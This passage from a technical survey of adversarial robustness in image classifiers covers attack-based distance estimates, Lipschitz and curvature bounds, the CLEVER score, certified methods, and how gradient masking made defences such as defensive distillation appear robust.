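Each input's distance should be the smallest that any of several attacks finds, because a single attack may overestimate the distance much more on one model than on another. Pintor and colleagues' results for two defended MNIST networks show this. The first, trained on l2 attacks, had a median l2 distance between 2.50 and 2.78 under all five attacks. The second, trained for provable l-infinity robustness, had a median of 2.97 under FAB but 0.79 under DDN. FAB alone would have ranked the second network higher, although that network's true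 median is less than a third of FAB's figure.

Finally, comparisons should report clean accuracy along with the distance. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has a clean accuracy of 10%, but its mean distance is infinite because no perturbation can change its correct answer on pictures of cats.

### Adversarial training against a gradient penalty

Finlay and Oberman compared adversarial training to training on the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the squared l2 norm of the input gradient. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images with four methods and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The methods were projected gradient descent, the Carlini-Wagner attack, the Boundary attack (which uses no gradients) and LogBarrier (which does not depend on the gradient near the original image). Projected gradient descent found the closest adversarial example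 for most images, but one of the other attacks found a closer one for a significant share.

Their results are in the first three columns below. The last column is a recalculation, explained after the table.

| Training | Clean error | Mean l2 distance | Mean if the reported figure leaves out misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36% | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adversarial, l-infinity limit 2/255 | 6.17% | 0.66 | 0.62 |
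| Adversarial, l-infinity limit 8/255 | 16.33% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Gradient penalty, strength 0.1 | 8.03% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty, strength 1 | 20.31% | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Both methods made the mean distance five to seven times as large as ordinary training did. No plausible flaw in the measurement would remove a difference that large. The ranking of the two methods is much less certain, even though the network with the stronger penalty has the largest distance.

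The l2 distances in the table favour the gradient penalty, because it acted on the l2 norm of the gradient, while the adversarially trained networks were trained on l-infinity attacks. A fair l2 comparison would have needed adversarial training on l2 attacks. When Finlay and Oberman tested l-infinity robustness, with a penalty on the matching l1 norm of the gradient, adversarial training did better. At 8/255, its best network misclassified 46.0% of the images, compared with 58.7% for the best network with a penalty.

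Clean error further complicates the ranking. The stronger penalty gained 0.07 in distance over adversarial training at 8/255, but its clean error was four points higher. The milder penalty and adversarial training at 2/255 are the only pair in which one network is better on both measures. Adversarial training has the lower clean error and a distance about 5% larger, even though it was trained for the other norm, but a different set of attacks might reverse that small difference in distance.

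Finlay and Oberman do not say whether they count misclassified images as zero in the mean distance. If they do, the reported figures need no adjustment. If they average over only correctly classified images, multiplying the mean by the clean accuracy gives the figure with zeros included, assuming that the 1,000 images have about the same clean error as the full test set. The last column shows these adjusted figures. After the adjustment, the two adversarially trained networks both have a mean of 0.62, and the lead of the stronger penalty shrinks from 0.07 to 0.03.

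### Stored examples and single-step attacks

Before minimum-norm attacks were common, researchers often tested defences in other ways. Shaham and colleagues ran two such tests on networks they trained with their min-max method.

In the first experiment, they collected adversarial examples for an ordinarily trained baseline network, 1,203 for MNIST and 1,712 for CIFAR-10, each made in one step from an image that the baseline classified correctly. They then retrained the network with perturbations limited in l1, l2 or l-infinity norm and tested the new networks on the stored examples. Training with the l-infinity limit worked best, giving 79.96% accuracy on the MNIST examples and 65.01% on the CIFAR-10 ones. With the l1 limit, accuracy on the MNIST examples was only 33.83%. Clean accuracy rose slightly in every case, from 99.09% to 99.33% for the best MNIST network.

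If a retrained network classifies a stored example correctly, we learn almost nothing about the distance to its nearest adversarial example. The stored perturbation follows the baseline's gradient, and the retrained network has a different gradient, so its nearest adversarial example probably lies in another direction. Only the errors bound the distance. For the roughly 240 MNIST examples that the best network got wrong, the distance is at most the size of the stored perturbation.

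The comparison is also unfair to the baseline, which scores 0% because of how Shaham and colleagues chose the examples. A second network with ordinary training and different initial weights would probably also have scored above zero, so without that control it is unclear how much of the 79.96% is due to the defence.

The second test is better because it attacks each network through its own gradient. Shaham and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method at a range of strengths and plotted accuracy against ε. The retrained networks stayed well above the baseline on both datasets. However, accuracy under a single step can be much higher than accuracy under a longer search, so these plots can overstate robust accuracy. The overstatement may also differ between the networks, because the retrained ones had learned from single-step perturbations, and those with the l-infinity limit had trained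 on the same kind of step that the test used. Part of their lead could therefore come from resistance to that one step, and several smaller steps could still find closer adversarial examples.

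## What slope and curvature say about the distance

An attack can find an adversarial example within some distance of an input, but it cannot show that none is closer. The slope and curvature of the loss can provide an argument that covers every smaller perturbation. The classifier cannot err until the loss has risen by a certain amount, so a limit on how fast the loss rises sets a minimum distance to the nearest adversarial example.

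### Dividing the gap by the steepest slope

Let ℓ(x) be the loss at the nominal input and ℓ_0 a threshold below which the answer is always correct. For the cross-entropy loss, ℓ_0 is log 2. The gap, c = ℓ_0 − ℓ(x), is how far the loss must rise before an error is possible. If the slope of the loss, measured in the dual norm, is at most L everywhere, then

ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + L‖δ‖

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. An adversarial example has a loss of at least ℓ_0, so L‖δ‖ must be at least c, and

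adversarial distance ≥ c / L

In their l2 experiments, Finlay and Oberman calculated this bound using a loss equal to the highest wrong-class probability minus the correct-class probability, rather than cross-entropy. This loss is negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong, so ℓ_0 is 0 and the gap is at most 1.

The bound is usually far too small, because L is the steepest slope over all inputs. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, Finlay and Oberman report an average slope of 3.05 and a maximum of 122. An image with a gap of 0.7 then has a guaranteed distance of 0.7/122, or about 0.006, which is also the average bound they report for this network. Their attacks found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.12, twenty times the bound. Under l-infinity attacks, the bound could not rule out 100% error at any distance for any of the networks.

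L is also hard to find. The usual proven upper bound on it is the product of the largest stretch factors of all the layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes this bound as easy to compute but typically loose. It is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most comes out as the direction that the next layer stretches most. If these directions were random and independent, a refinement by Virmaux and Scaman (2018) would lower the bound by a factor of about π for each pair of neighbouring layers, or about 30,000 for a network of ten wide layers. The layers of a trained network are not independent, so the real factor will differ.

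### Using the slope at the image itself

Finlay and Oberman get a better bound by using the gradient g at the nominal input and adding an allowance for the error of the straight-line approximation. They write this allowance as

ω(ε) = the largest value of ℓ(x + δ) − [ℓ(x) + g·δ] over all inputs x and all δ of size at most ε

For any perturbation of size at most ε, the loss is then at most ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖\* + ω(ε). No such perturbation can cause an error if

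ε‖g‖\* + ω(ε) < c

The guaranteed distance is the largest ε for which this holds. It is large if the gap is large, the gradient is small and the straight-line error is small. A small gradient alone does not guarantee a large distance. For instance, dividing the loss by ten makes both the gradient and the gap ten times smaller, and the distance does not change.

In their figures for a network adversarially trained at 8/255, the average slope was 0.40 and the maximum 2.52, while ω was 0.02 at an l2 distance of 0.5 and 0.06 at a distance of 1. For an image with the average slope and a gap of 0.45, a perturbation of size 0.5 can raise the loss by at most 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.22, so it cannot cause an error. At size 1 the limit is 0.46, just above the gap, so the guaranteed distance is slightly less than 1. Using the maximum slope instead of the local gradient would guarantee a distance of only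 0.45/2.52 = 0.18.

The next table compares the average of each bound with the average distance that attacks found, all in l2. On ImageNet, an answer counts as wrong only if the correct class is outside the network's top five.

| Training | Bound from steepest slope | Bound from local slope and ω | Distance found by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.006 | 0 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, 2/255 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
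| CIFAR-10, adversarial, 8/255 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient penalty 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient penalty 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.036 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet, gradient penalty 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| ImageNet, gradient penalty 1 | 0.26 | 1.23 | 1.75 |

For the defended CIFAR-10 networks, the local bound is between 54% and 74% of the distance found by attacks, which is close for a calculation that needs only one gradient per image once ω is known. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, ω at a distance of 0.5 is 1.80, more than the largest possible gap, so the bound cannot guarantee that distance for any image. The CIFAR-10 network with the stronger penalty is best according to both the steepest-slope bound and the attacks, while the one adversarially trained at 8/255 is best according to the local bound.

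But nobody can compute L or ω exactly for networks of this size. Finlay and Oberman estimated both from samples, and some of the results cannot be true bounds. In l-infinity, they used ω to calculate an upper limit on the error rate under attack. For the network adversarially trained at 2/255, the limit at that perturbation size was 16.0%, but the attacks caused 16.8% error. For the milder of two gradient penalties, the limit was 19.4% and the error was 24.9%. For the stronger one, at 8/255, the limit was 55.3% and the error was 58.7%. Finlay and Oberman attribute such failures to the difficulty of estimating ω and call their bounds heuristic measures.

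### The curvature theorem

The allowance ω combines every way in which the loss can depart from a straight line. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, isolate the part due to curvature. They consider two classes and assume that the loss near the nominal input is quadratic:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives. Let ν be its largest eigenvalue, which they assume is not negative, and u the corresponding eigenvector, the direction in which the loss curves upwards most strongly. A perturbation of l2 length α raises this quadratic loss by at most ‖g‖α + ½να². Setting that expression equal to the gap c and solving for α gives the lower bound:

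distance ≥ (‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

The upper bound comes from moving along u, with the sign chosen so that the gradient term also raises the loss. The formula is the same, except that |g·u|, the size of the gradient's component along u, replaces ‖g‖.

With a gap of 1 and a gradient norm of 1, the lower bound is (√(1 + 2ν) − 1)/ν. The table shows its values at four levels of curvature. The upper bound assumes that |g·u| is 0.5, and the last column gives the distance when the gradient is zero.

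| Curvature ν | Lower bound, gradient norm 1 | Upper bound, gradient norm 1 | Distance, zero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | unlimited |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

At zero curvature, the lower bound is the gap divided by the slope. If the gap and the gradient at the image stay the same, the adversarial example moves closer to the image as curvature increases.

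The last column matters for any defence that only reduces the gradient. With zero gradient, the quadratic loss still reaches the threshold when ½να² = c, so the distance is √(2c/ν). At a curvature of 12, reducing the gradient norm from 1 to 0 raises the lower bound only from 0.33 to 0.41. Reducing the curvature to 1 while keeping the gradient norm at 1 would raise it to 0.73.

The gap between the two bounds depends on the angle between the gradient g and u, and their ratio is at most ‖g‖/|g·u|. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that |g·u|/‖g‖ averaged 0.43 for an ordinarily trained network and 0.90 after further training on adversarial examples. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions would give about 0.02. For an image with the average value, the bounds therefore differ by a factor of at most 2.3 before the extra training and 1.1 after it.

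This analysis uses a quadratic approximation, but the real loss can bend more sharply than the approximation predicts a short way from the image. The problem is acute for ReLU networks, whose logits are piecewise linear. The second derivatives of the logits are zero almost everywhere, even where the slope changes abruptly a short distance away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measure curvature from the change in the gradient over a finite step. This captures more of what an attacker can exploit, but the result depends on the step's length.

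The theorem is also stated for l2. Dividing an l2 distance by √d, about 55 for CIFAR-10, gives a bound for l-infinity attacks, but this bound is usually loose.

### The local linearity measure

Qin and colleagues avoid the quadratic assumption by measuring the straight-line error directly. Their local linearity measure is

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ|

The inequality that links it to robustness has a two-line proof. Add and subtract g·δ, then use the fact that the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values:

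ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = g·δ + [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ]

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ(ε, x)

The measure γ is defined for a single image and counts departures from the straight line in both directions, whereas Finlay and Oberman's ω is the worst case over all images and counts only cases where the loss rises above the line. Because γ is local, it can give a useful bound for an image if the loss is close to linear nearby, even if it bends sharply elsewhere. No perturbation of size ε can cause an error at x if ε‖g‖\* + γ(ε, x) is less than the gap. In l2, if no eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix exceeds ν in absolute value anywhere in the neighbourhood, γ is at most ½νε², which leads back to the formula in the curvature theorem.

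Computing γ exactly is as hard as finding the worst perturbation, because both require maximising over the whole neighbourhood. Qin and colleagues approximate it with 50 steps of projected gradient descent. This search can miss the maximum, so the measured γ may be too small and any distance calculated from it may be too large.

For the cross-entropy loss, a small γ also limits the slope. Suppose that, to first order, a perturbation changes the logits by Δ_1 to Δ_K, and let m be the average of these changes, weighted by the softmax probabilities. The gradient then predicts a rise in loss of m − Δ_y. The curvature of the softmax adds half the weighted variance of the changes:

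½ [p_1(Δ_1 − m)² + … + p_K(Δ_K − m)²]

One of the terms in the brackets is p_y(Δ_y − m)², which is p_y times the square of the predicted rise. A large predicted rise therefore implies a large departure from the straight line, unless p_y is small. Qin and colleagues prove a precise version:

|g·δ| ≤ √(2(γ + e)/p_y)

where e is the error of this second-order approximation. If the correct class has probability 0.84, γ is 0.01 and e is negligible, the gradient can predict a rise of at most 0.15. The result is only as good as the assumption about e, which nobody has bounded for a real network.

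### Are networks too linear or not linear enough?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues contrast this with their finding that a more linear loss makes a network more robust. The two claims are compatible because a linear function can have a steep or shallow slope.

If the gap is again 1, a straight loss with a slope of 10 gives a distance of 0.1, and a straight loss with a slope of 1 gives a distance of 1. With a slope of 1 and a curvature of 12, the distance is at least 0.33. For a given slope, less curvature means a larger distance, but the steep straight loss here still has a smaller distance than the shallow curved one. The 2014 argument is about slope, since it rests on many small effects adding up.

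The claims are also about different functions, the network's response to its input in the 2014 argument and the loss in the later one. In the earlier two-class linear example, the logits were exactly linear, yet the loss at the decision boundary was 0.33 above its straight-line prediction. Strong logit responses and loss curvature still tend to occur together because, by Qin and colleagues' inequality, logits that respond strongly to a perturbation also cause the cross-entropy loss to curve when the correct class has a high probability.

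### CLEVER: estimating the steepest nearby slope

A global Lipschitz constant underestimates the distance to the decision boundary, while the gradient at a single point can overestimate it. A local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope within a given neighbourhood of the image, lies between these two slopes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) estimates the local constant by sampling and calls the resulting score CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness).

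The score is an estimate of Hein and Andriushchenko's bound, mentioned earlier, which uses logits instead of the loss. If L_j is the steepest slope of the logit difference z_y − z_j within a distance R of a correctly classified image, the bound is

adversarial distance ≥ the smaller of R and min over j of (z_y − z_j)/L_j

The limit R is needed because L_j says nothing about slopes outside the neighbourhood. Weng and colleagues extend the proof to ReLU networks. To estimate L_j, they proceed as follows:

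1. Draw 1,024 random points from the neighbourhood, compute the dual norm of the gradient at each, and keep the largest value.
2. Repeat this 500 times to obtain 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end point as the estimate of L_j.

The last step uses extreme value theory. If the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws converges as the number of draws grows, the limiting distribution must belong to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit, as gradient norms near an image do if the local Lipschitz constant is finite. The upper limit of the fitted distribution can therefore lie above every sampled value. The fit passed a standard statistical test for nearly all of the images.

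Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores with the distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack and an iterative form of the fast gradient sign method. On eight small networks, the Carlini-Wagner attack's average l2 distance was 1.2 to 3.5 times the average score. For an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10, for example, the attack's distance was 0.195 and the score was 0.072. In l-infinity, the smaller of the two attack distances was 3 to 13 times the score. A gap is expected because attacks overestimate the true distance and even the exact CLEVER bound would usually underestimate it.

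But averages can hide individual failures. If an attack finds an adversarial example at a smaller distance than the score, the score cannot be a lower bound for that image. On Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, this happened in l2 for 15% to 25% of images, depending on which wrong class the attack aimed at, though the score was usually only slightly too large. On two other ImageNet networks the share was at most 4%, and in l-infinity there were no such cases. These figures are minimums, since a stronger attack might have found more such images.

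One reason for caution is that the samples drawn by Weng and colleagues give little direct information about the slopes an attacker would meet on the way to an adversarial example. The points were drawn uniformly from a neighbourhood with R = 5. In an l2 ball of 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the volume lies close to the surface, and the share within 99% of the radius from the centre is 0.99 to the power 3,072, or about 4 in 100 trillion. Practically every sample is therefore about 5 from the image, whereas adversarial examples for the CIFAR-10 network lay at about 0.2.

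### The staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case in which the score fails completely. The example is an ordinary, vulnerable network that first rounds each input value up to the nearest multiple of 1/255. This hardly changes the network's behaviour on 8-bit images, but the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so a randomly sampled point almost never has a non-zero gradient. CLEVER therefore estimates the slope as zero and gives the network the highest possible robustness score.

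The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous. Narrower ramps make it less likely that any sample will land on one. For a CIFAR-10 image, CLEVER draws 512,000 points with 3,072 coordinates each, about 1.6 billion values in total, so the samples would probably miss every ramp only if the ramps covered less than about a billionth of the input range. The example is mathematically sound, but a ramp that narrow is effectively a jump on an ordinary computer.

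Goodfellow's broader argument applies even without a deliberate staircase. Computers round numbers, so every function they compute is either constant or moves in jumps. Rounding can turn a very small gradient into zero, for instance when a sigmoid unit receives a large input and its output barely changes. Goodfellow writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and a user with a good CLEVER score cannot tell from it whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed in this way.

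Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they designed the score for people who can see inside the network. Such a user would know about the rounding step and could use the standard workaround of keeping the rounding when computing the output but treating it as the identity function when computing the gradient. They add that CLEVER works on logits, which avoids gradients that vanish in the softmax.

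They tested the workaround on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two kinds of preprocessing that block gradients: rounding colours to 3 bits and JPEG compression. Both lowered the score. With the second most likely class as the target, it fell from 0.142 without preprocessing to 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with compression. For two other choices of target class, it fell by about a fifth to a quarter.

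This workaround handles the staircase example if the user knows the staircase is there. It does not address the point about silent failure, because the user must still find the cause and choose a suitable replacement. It also does not apply to the Inception-v3 images, where the score exceeded a known adversarial distance even though there was no staircase.

### From estimates to certificates

A certificate is a proven lower bound on the adversarial distance. The algebra in the bounds above is sound, but the constants are hard to establish. For a bound to give a certificate, its constant must be an upper limit on the slope or curvature throughout the neighbourhood. An estimate from samples does not guarantee this, however well the statistical model fits.

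In their reply, Weng and colleagues prove that the square-root formula of the curvature theorem holds exactly, with no quadratic assumption, if ν is the largest curvature anywhere in the neighbourhood and the logits are twice differentiable. They then estimate that maximum by sampling, so the resulting scores are also estimates. On a small CIFAR-10 network, these curvature-based scores averaged between 0.026 and 0.051, close to the slope-based ones. The Carlini-Wagner attack's distances were about four to seven times as large as either.

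Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, supply the missing step with a proven upper limit on curvature. They start from two consecutive functions, the first with slope at most s_1 and curvature at most k_1, the second with slope at most s_2 and curvature at most k_2. In l2, the curvature of the combination is at most

k_1 s_2 + k_2 s_1²

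Applying this rule layer by layer gives a limit for the whole network. The rule requires smooth activation functions such as tanh, so it does not cover ReLU networks. It also multiplies worst cases across layers, so the limit can become loose, as a product of slopes can. To tighten it, Entesari and colleagues fix one of the two points being compared at the image. For the tanh function at an input of 2, this lowers the slope limit from 1 to 0.582.

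They also work out when the curvature certificate is better than the slope certificate. For a margin of 1, a gradient norm of 1 at the image and a proven slope limit of 3, the slope certificate is 1/3. The curvature certificate equals this when the proven curvature limit is 12 (0.33 in the earlier table) and is larger when the limit is lower.

One can also use the same curvature limit to prove that an adversarial example exists, by the kind of reasoning that Daniely and Mehalel applied to random networks. With a margin of 1, a gradient norm of 2 and a curvature of at most 1, the two formulas show, without an attack, that the distance to the decision boundary is between 0.45 and 0.59. If the curvature limit is too large relative to the gradient, the formulas give only the lower bound.

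According to Luo and colleagues, certified methods still trade off tight bounds against the ability to handle large networks. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, and under a common assumption in complexity theory, even approximating it is hard. Integer programming can find the exact local constant of a ReLU network, and hence a proven radius, but only for small networks. Semidefinite programming gives proven bounds that are tighter than the product of layer norms, but it takes much more computation. CLEVER handles large networks and often gives tight estimates, but Luo and colleagues classify it as lacking a formal certificate.

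Another approach is to design the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known in advance. If every layer is an orthogonal matrix followed by an activation function with slope at most 1, no layer can enlarge a change to the input, so the logit vector moves by at most the l2 length of the perturbation. The worst such move lowers the correct logit and raises one other by equal amounts, which reduces the margin by √2 times the length of the move. The proven distance is therefore the margin divided by √2. The restriction can leave the network less able to fit complicated functions, partly because ReLUs shrink gradients. Some designs replace ReLUs with a function that sorts small groups of values, which preserves the gradient's length.

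The standard attention layer in transformers, which underlie large language models and many recent image models, has no finite global Lipschitz constant, so the simplest bound, gap divided by L, guarantees nothing. Luo and colleagues describe modified attention layers with a finite constant, but for one of these the proven upper bound on the constant in l2 still grows slightly faster than the square root of the input sequence's length.

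Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier without using the network's Lipschitz constant. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and averages the network's answers, and the certificate applies to this averaged classifier. Finlay and Oberman used it to check their estimates for the CIFAR-10 network with the stronger gradient penalty. At an l2 distance of 0.5, smoothing certified an error of at most 63%, while their local bound gave 50%. The first figure applies to the averaged classifier and the second to the network itself, so smoothing cannot confirm that the local bound is valid. Two methods designed for smoothing achieved certified errors of 57% and 43% at the same distance, but each prediction takes tens of thousands of passes through the network.

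## When small gradients do not mean robustness

A small gradient at the unperturbed input guarantees little robustness unless the gradient also stays small between the input and the decision boundary. Gradient masking occurs when an attacker's gradients are useless even though adversarial examples remain close to the input. Gradient-based attacks then fail, and the average gradient norm may be low. The scale of the logits, a saturated softmax and a jagged loss surface can all cause gradient masking.

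### Rescaling the logits

Multiplying all logits by a positive constant c leaves every adversarial distance unchanged but alters the loss gradient. For a linear classifier with two classes and a margin of m, the gradient's dual norm becomes

c ‖w_y − w_k‖\* / (1 + exp(cm))

For a correctly classified input, the exponential grows faster than c, so large logits make the gradient vanish. The table applies this to the earlier linear example, with a margin of 2 and weights that differ by 0.02 in each of 3,072 coordinates. As before, the gap is how much the loss must rise to reach log 2.

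| Logits multiplied by | l1 norm of the loss gradient | Gap divided by gradient norm | True l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 7.3 | 0.077 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.0000013 | 550,000 | 0.033 |

Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so the straight-line estimate of 550,000 for the distance to the boundary is far too large. It fails because the loss stays near zero for most of the way and then climbs to 0.69 at the boundary. Almost all of that rise is a departure from the straight line, so Qin and colleagues' local linearity measure is also about 0.69 at the boundary, and a bound that includes the measure remains valid.

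Gradient norms are comparable only between networks whose logits have a similar scale. Dividing the margin by the norm of its own gradient removes this dependence on scale, because multiplying the logits by a constant c multiplies both the margin and its gradient norm by c.

### Saturation

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability of that class minus its label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The input gradient is the sum over classes of this difference times the gradient of the logit with respect to the input. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, all the differences are close to zero, so the input gradient can be small even if the logits respond strongly to the input.

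A tiny gradient does not in itself stop FGSM or an l-infinity PGD attack, because both use only the signs of the derivatives. They fail when the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) gives an example from networks that detect whether a ballot bubble is filled in. For one image, the two logits are 49.2 and −48.6. The wrong class should have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but this is below the range that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision, and the computed value is zero. The correct class gets a probability of exactly 1, so the differences between the probabilities and their labels are both zero and the attack has no direction to follow. For a similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, the wrong class's probability is about 10⁻¹⁶ and the gradient is nonzero.

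One of these networks, a ResNet-20 trained on clear marks with no added defence, kept 100% robust accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, even at a limit of 255/255, where the attacker can replace the whole image. When the attack used the difference between the logits instead, accuracy was 92.1% at 32/255, 50% at 64/255 and 0% at 255/255. The same architecture, also with no added defence but trained on a mix that included ambiguous marks, scored 64.7% at 16/255 with cross-entropy, but 0% at 4/255 with the logit difference.

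Saturation probably also explains a result for an ordinary ResNet-50 in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024). Out of 10,000 ImageNet images, about 25 (0.25%) survived ten steps of PGD. The mean l1 norm of the gradient was 0.030 on the surviving images and 3,021 on the rest. Judged by gradient norm, the survivors would have seemed stable, but AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.00%.

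### A jagged surface

A rough surface can also make the slope at one point misleading. Suppose the loss rises with a slope of 10 in some direction and has a ripple with an amplitude of 0.01 and a wavelength of one brightness level, 1/255. The ripple changes the loss by at most 0.01, but its slope reaches 2π × 0.01 × 255 ≈ 16, which is enough to cancel or reverse the underlying slope at the nominal input. Goodfellow's staircase, on which the CLEVER score failed, is an extreme case.

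Training can produce rough loss surfaces by accident. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024, *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*) studied TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on nominal and perturbed inputs. They repeated the training on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, with different random seeds. The table compares a typical run with a masked one.

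| | Clean accuracy | PGD, ten steps | AutoAttack | Square Attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical run | 53.6% | 24.4% | 20.3% | 24.3% |
| Masked run | 55.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% | 12.2% |

A researcher who relied on PGD would have kept the masked network, since it scores higher on both clean and perturbed images. Its true robust accuracy is at most about half that of the other network. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, causes most of the drop in accuracy, and the masked network's loss surface looks rugged when plotted. Masking appeared in 7 of 10 runs with these settings, in all 10 when the batch size was halved, and in none when it was doubled.

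Masking can occur even when gradients are large. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples at 16/255. Its accuracy was 88.5% under FGSM at that limit, higher than its 71.0% on clean images, but 0.0% under PGD. Along the gradient direction from an image, the loss rose sharply and then fell, so a single long step overshot the peak. The network's average gradient norm was 0.74, compared with 0.02 for a network trained with PGD at 8/255. In this case the large gradient norm correctly indicated that the network was fragile, although its accuracy under FGSM suggested that it was robust.

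### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence to fail in this way set out to shrink the gradients. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reasoned that small gradients would leave an attacker little to exploit. Their method uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before computing the probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation has four steps:

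1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it assigns to each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using those probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation against an attack that makes large changes to at most 112 input values to produce a chosen wrong class. Distillation at a temperature of 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The gradients almost disappeared, with a mean size below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images before distillation. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) later reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also resisted FGSM.

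They argued theoretically that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. They expected the weights to preserve this lower sensitivity when the temperature returned to 1, but noted that this needed more formal analysis. However, the logits do not stay fixed during training. The network learns logits about 100 times larger so that its probabilities are still confident after division by a temperature of 100. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the average l1 norm of the logits was 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. Logits that large saturate the softmax once the temperature is back at 1.

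To fix this, Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient. With this and two smaller changes, the attack reached its chosen class on 96.4% of MNIST images and altered about 36 pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and altered 45 pixels. This removes the evidence that distillation makes a network more robust, but it does not show that distillation makes it less robust, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

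In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, which works on the logits and so avoids the softmax. It succeeded on every distilled network they tried, but distillation increased the average l2 perturbation the attack needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner consider this benefit marginal. The 80% increase on CIFAR-10 is more than marginal, but far less than the original success rates implied.

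They also varied the temperature T from 1 to 100 on MNIST. The older attack failed more often as the temperature rose, while the distance found by the new attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). FGSM still failed after they divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

### Obfuscated gradients

Defensive distillation was one of many such cases. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust against attackers with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for masking that follows from the design of the defence. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

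They found three ways in which a defence can obfuscate its gradients, and a remedy for each:

- Shattered gradients come from operations such as rounding, which have no useful derivative. The attacker can use the workaround that Weng and colleagues applied to CLEVER, with a suitable smooth approximation in place of the identity function.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).
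- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, for instance a loop that cleans the image before classification. The attacker can search over a different variable, chosen so that the loop leaves the image unchanged, or use a smooth approximation again.

The following results are all for l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.031, or about 8/255. The third defence was tested on ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10.

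| Defence | How it works | Accuracy under original attack | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a string of zeros and ones | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | As above | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
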